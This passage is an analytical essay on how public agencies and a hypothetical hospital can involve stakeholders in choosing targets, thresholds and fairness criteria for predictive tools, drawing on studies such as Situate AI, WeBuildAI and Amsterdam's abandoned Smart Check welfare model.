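The Danish agency had made its main decision before the caseworkers discussed it. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) wrote *The Situate AI Guidebook* to help public agencies hold such discussions earlier, while they are still deciding whether to build or adopt a tool. They developed it with seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates, drawn mostly from four American agencies and three advocacy groups. In individual or small-group sessions, participants proposed questions that an agency should answer before deciding, then commented on those from earlier participants.

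The result was a list of 132 questions, of which 52 concern the tool's goals, 38 society and the law, 18 data and modelling, and 24 how the agency would run the tool. One question is what problems the tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. An analyst's story illustrates why this is worth asking. Leaders at the analyst's agency wanted a model that would find fraud where nobody yet suspected it, and presented it as "this cool thing we could do". The analysts tried to talk them out of it because the model would have raised many false alarms and produced more referrals than the agency could investigate.

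The suggested process has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the people whose work or knowledge bears on them.
2. The group picks its questions from a shorter recommended list, discusses them, and notes where it disagrees or lacks information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a reply to each.
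4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments from the public and says what it will do about them.

The researchers at first required everyone to agree on the recommendation. They dropped the rule after participants told them it was impractical because people in an agency have different values. This was probably wise, since a group that must agree can usually find wording vague enough for everyone to accept, which the developers then have to interpret. If the group writes down a counter-argument instead, the developers can at least see what the dispute was about.

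Frontline workers had doubts about speaking freely in front of their managers. One wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy colleagues would otherwise stay away and those who came might not be typical. The same worker thought some would prefer to meet on their own first and bring a written list of concerns, since raising a hand in a mixed meeting could be "a bit daunting". Either arrangement would make it easier to hear objections, but leaders could still turn down the recommendation that comes out of the process. Kawakami and colleagues say they do not yet know how well the guidebook works in practice. Its questions come from people imagining a good discussion, and a director facing a grant deadline may skip most of them.

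### The hotline and the newborns

A group can also agree on a goal that its data cannot support. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for this, based on 774 examples of AI systems, 261 of which had caused harm. A team first writes down the need it wants to meet, the task the system would support, what the system would predict and what data it would use. The team then places the idea on three grids. The first compares expected performance with required performance. The second compares the likely gap in performance between groups of people with how much that gap would matter. The third compares how often the system will be wrong with how bad the errors will be. Four more grids help when the team is unsure, for example about the quality of the data or how easily staff could spot a mistake. The team then revises the idea or looks for another.

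To show how this works, the researchers compared two models from Allegheny County. One is the screening tool used on the child-abuse hotline. The other supports Hello Baby, a programme that offers help to parents of newborns.

| | Family Screening Tool | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Removal from home within two years | Foster care by age three |
| What the county does with it | Decides whether to investigate a report | Offers the family extra support |
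| Result of a false alarm | An investigation the family did not need | An offer the family can decline |
| Result of a missed case | A child may stay in danger | The family can still use services open to everyone |
| Performance needed, according to the researchers | Excellent | Moderate |

The two models predict similar outcomes from the same kind of county records, with the same gaps and biases. They differ mainly in what happens to a family with a high score. This suggests that changing what a high score leads to could ease some conflicts inside an institution without resolving them. Leaders and frontline staff could still disagree about Hello Baby's threshold, but each side would lose less by conceding.

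However, the researchers placed both tools on the grids themselves, years after the hotline tool had attracted criticism, so the exercise does not show that a county team would have seen the problem in advance. Some of their placements are also debatable. They count the unjust separation of a family as a possible result of a false alarm, but a county official might reply that a high score leads at most to an investigation and that only a judge can remove a child. They also write that the hotline tool failed to generate value, although the study by Rittenhouse and her co-authors found fewer missed cases after the county adopted it. The grids cannot settle such a dispute, but both sides could use them to see that they disagree about how severe an error is, not how accurate the model is.

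Hello Baby could not replace the hotline tool either, because when a teacher reports a bruise, someone has to decide whether to investigate, with or without a score. And a family may not see an offer of help as harmless if it comes from the county department that investigates parents.

The same method is also relevant to systems that an institution buys ready-made. Saxena and colleagues describe how Thomson Reuters, which sold software for detecting suspicious financial transactions, also began offering fraud detection to public benefits agencies. A bank can freeze an odd payment until someone has checked it, but an agency that suspends a family's benefits may leave the family without money for food. The agency also has to rely on patchier data. A buyer who asks only how well a product has worked for other customers could miss this difference, because the harm from an error depends on what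 the buyer does with the output.

### Asking parents and social workers what is fair

Judging how bad an error is requires a view about what is fair, and most people have never had to state theirs in a form a developer could use. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, tried to help people state their views. They interviewed 12 people for about 90 minutes each, using invented cases modelled on Allegheny's data. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents.

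Participants compared pairs of children and said whether the model should give one of them priority. They also examined the model's errors for different groups. For each of five characteristics, including age and race, they said whether a fair model would have to meet each of three conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | The model makes each kind of error equally often for every group | 66.7% |
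| Statistical parity | The model rates the same share of every group as high risk | 43.3% |
| Unawareness | The model does not use the characteristic at all | 41.7% |

Participants understood the questions in different ways, so this result is not clear support for equalised odds. Some thought they were being asked whether a model that met the condition would be fair, some whether a fair model had to meet it, and others whether developers should force the model to meet it. One participant rejected statistical parity because balancing the numbers on purpose would be "manipulating the situation", but it is unclear whether she would have objected to equal numbers that arose by themselves. Several people who wanted equal error rates also did not want accuracy to fall for any group, though lowering it for one group is sometimes the only way to make the rates equal.

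The pairs of cases left less room for misunderstanding. The participants were unanimous on one of the 14 pairs, in which one child faced a more serious allegation than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five wanted to treat both alike. Pairs with many differences were hard to judge, and some participants resorted to counting the points for and against each child.

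The exercise did not change the county's tool, and the researchers did not intend it to. For ethical reasons they interviewed no parents who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system, and no managers took part. The social workers' answers followed much the same pattern as the parents'. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, which is a problem for any method in which one representative speaks for "the social workers" or "the nurses".

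### Models that vote

To train a model on answers like these, a developer has to combine them. Cheng and colleagues mention letting people deliberate or using a voting rule. Min Kyung Lee and co-authors used a voting rule in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Someone at the charity has to choose a recipient for each donation. Choosing a nearby food pantry saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may serve a poorer area or may not have received anything for weeks.

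Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each had a say. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and a learning procedure built a model of each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Each then chose the model that best expressed their views. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings. The groups' votes were weighted differently, and the charity's staff had the largest share.

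Under the Borda count, a recipient earns points for its place in each ranking. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose three models rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third, while two others rank the school first, the shelter second and the pantry third. The pantry gets six points, the school seven and the shelter two, so the food goes to the school, although a simple majority vote would have sent it to the pantry. The Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable. Arrow's theorem implies that no voting rule is free of such oddities.

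Lee and her co-authors report that participants felt their models represented them well and came to see the process as fairer. In a test on the charity's past donations, the combined model distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making the trips longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. The software used the vote to recommend recipients for each donation, and a member of staff could choose a different one.

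This is the most complete attempt to put several groups' wishes into one system, but the setting was favourable. The charity makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, everyone involved wants hungry people to eat, and a poor choice usually means a longer drive or a less needy recipient. People could also vote only on factors that were in the data. A hospital's lawyers and nurses could build such models too, but someone would still have to decide how many votes each group gets. If the groups knew that their answers would determine the system's choices for years, they would also have a reason to exaggerate, as Fickinger and colleagues describe.

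### Amsterdam's trial and the decision to stop

Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look for errors or fraud, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and to choose them more fairly than caseworkers did. They took precautions that critics of such systems often ask for. The developers used a model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients.

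The council strongly opposed the project. The Netherlands had recently been through a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and members feared Smart Check would discriminate too. They also objected to its purpose, which treated people asking for help as suspects. Since the council could only advise, the city went ahead.

Tests on past cases showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the new version on live applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people for investigation than the existing process, and was little better than caseworkers at finding applications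 with real problems. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project.

The live trial was essential because a correction that works on old records can fail on new applicants, who may differ from the people the city chose to investigate in the past. Without the comparison with caseworkers, the city could have kept adjusting the model for bias and never noticed that the model did not reduce investigations. Officials had also stated a goal that the system could fail to meet, whereas almost any result would have counted as success if they had promised only to "support" caseworkers.

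The council was right to expect discrimination, although the people wrongly flagged in the trial were not mainly those it had worried about. Its deeper objection was that the city should not screen applicants this way, which no bias test could answer. If Smart Check had treated every group alike and found more fraud, the council could still have objected and the city could still have ignored it. The project stopped because Smart Check performed poorly by the city's own standards. An advisory body that opposes a system that works as intended needs some formal power, such as the right to force a vote by elected councillors.

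### One procedure, worked through

These methods have complementary strengths, and a hospital could combine them. The following example does this, but it is invented, and no real hospital has tested it.

A hospital is planning a score that will call a response nurse to a patient's bed. The chief executive begins with a one-page mandate that sets out the scope, authority and limits of the discussion. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends such a mandate, together with a log of arguments and counter-arguments. Under the hospital's mandate, the medical director will decide. The discussion covers the target, the threshold and the rules for staff, but cannot increase the number of nurses.

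Each group then meets separately and writes down what the score should predict and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The lawyers, nurses and ward managers all want it to predict whether a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Their cost ratios from the earlier example give thresholds of 10 percent for the lawyers, 25 percent for the nurses and 50 percent for the ward managers. The finance office wants to predict stays of more than ten days and would act at 50 percent.

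An analyst picks five past patients and looks up what happened to similar people. No model is needed at this stage. The table shows whether each group's rule would have sent a nurse.

| Patient | Chance of deterioration | Chance of a long stay | Lawyers | Nurses | Ward managers | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with pneumonia, breathing faster | 30% | 20% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Woman with a slight fever after surgery | 15% | 35% | Yes | No | No | No |
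| Man waiting for a care-home place | 3% | 80% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Man with heart failure and falling blood pressure | 55% | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young man recovering from asthma | 2% | 5% | No | No | No | No |

Everyone agrees about the last two patients. The man waiting for a care-home place needs a social worker to find him one, and a nurse arriving at his bed would not shorten his stay. Finance is therefore asking for a different tool. The medical director takes long stays out of the project and suggests a separate weekly list for the discharge team. Finance may resent this, but the alarm would not have shortened those stays.

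The two women show a real difference over errors. The analyst applies each group's threshold to last month's records. The lawyers' threshold would have produced 75 alarms a day, the nurses' 30 and the ward managers' 10. The response nurses can make about 30 visits a day. The lawyers may then decide that they overstated their ratio, or they may keep it and ask for more nurses, and either would be more useful than arguing about whether safety matters.

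The director chooses 25 percent, and the hospital files a record of the decision.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death within 12 hours |
| Threshold | 25 percent, treating a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm |
| Reason | The nurses' view of the harm, and a limit of about 30 visits a day |
| Decided by | The medical director, by name, with the date |
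| Dissent | The lawyers expect avoidable harm among patients who score between 10 and 25 percent |
| Reply | The hospital will count the patients in that range who deteriorate without a visit |
| Left to staff | Nurses can see scores between 10 and 25 percent and decide for themselves whether to visit |
| Stopping rule | Abandon the score if, in a six-week trial that hides it from staff, it finds no more cases than the current paper chart for the same number of visits |
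| Review | After three months, or sooner if the number of response nurses changes |

The entry under "Reason" lists harm and staffing separately, unlike Philadelphia's cost ratio. If the hospital later hires more nurses, the record will show that part of the argument for 25 percent no longer applies. The lawyers have a reason to state their dissent precisely, because it is a prediction the hospital can check. The director should set the stopping rule before the trial begins, since people who have spent a year on a project can usually find an excuse for a disappointing result.

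The nurses and lawyers still have only the power the chief executive gives them. A director could hear everyone, write polite replies and still do what finance wanted. The record makes this easier to notice but does not prevent it. The hospital could go further and let the head of nursing block the launch if there are more alarms than the nurses can answer. This veto would be narrow, cover a matter the nurses know best, and be harder to misuse than a general right to refuse.

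If the hospital is buying a finished product, much of the procedure comes too late, but the sample cases can still be used to test the product. If its purchasing rules and the vendor allow it, the hospital can run the five patients and last month's records through the product before signing and compare the alarms with what each group asked for. The hospital can usually still set the threshold and the rules for staff, but if the product predicts long stays, the hospital should look for another one.

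Goals also change after a system goes into use. Danish job centres suspended employment assistance from 12 March to 15 May 2020 because of COVID-19, and caseworkers had to assess people's needs remotely. Ammitzbøll Flügge and Møller interviewed six caseworkers every week for ten weeks. *From Efficiency to Care* (2020) describes a shift in what the caseworkers felt accountable for, from efficiency towards care. A score trained on the earlier goal would have kept predicting the same thing. A fixed review date would probably have come too late, which is why the hospital's record also names an event that brings the review forward. This could be an epidemic or the closure of a ward.

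Some disagreements are better left for staff to settle case by case. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders, Belgium, appear to hold valuable information about job seekers that the risk score lacks. In the larger Colorado trial, teams that were free to ignore a child's score seem to have used it well. Whether the woman with a slight fever needs a visit may likewise depend on how she looks and what she says, which a nurse on the ward can judge better than a committee that meets months earlier. But discretion works less well when staff are short of time or will be blamed whatever they do. If the hospital leaves these patients to the nurses' judgment and then disciplines a nurse every time a patient deteriorates, the nurses will soon visit them all, and the hospital will in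 effect be using the lawyers' threshold without anyone having chosen it.
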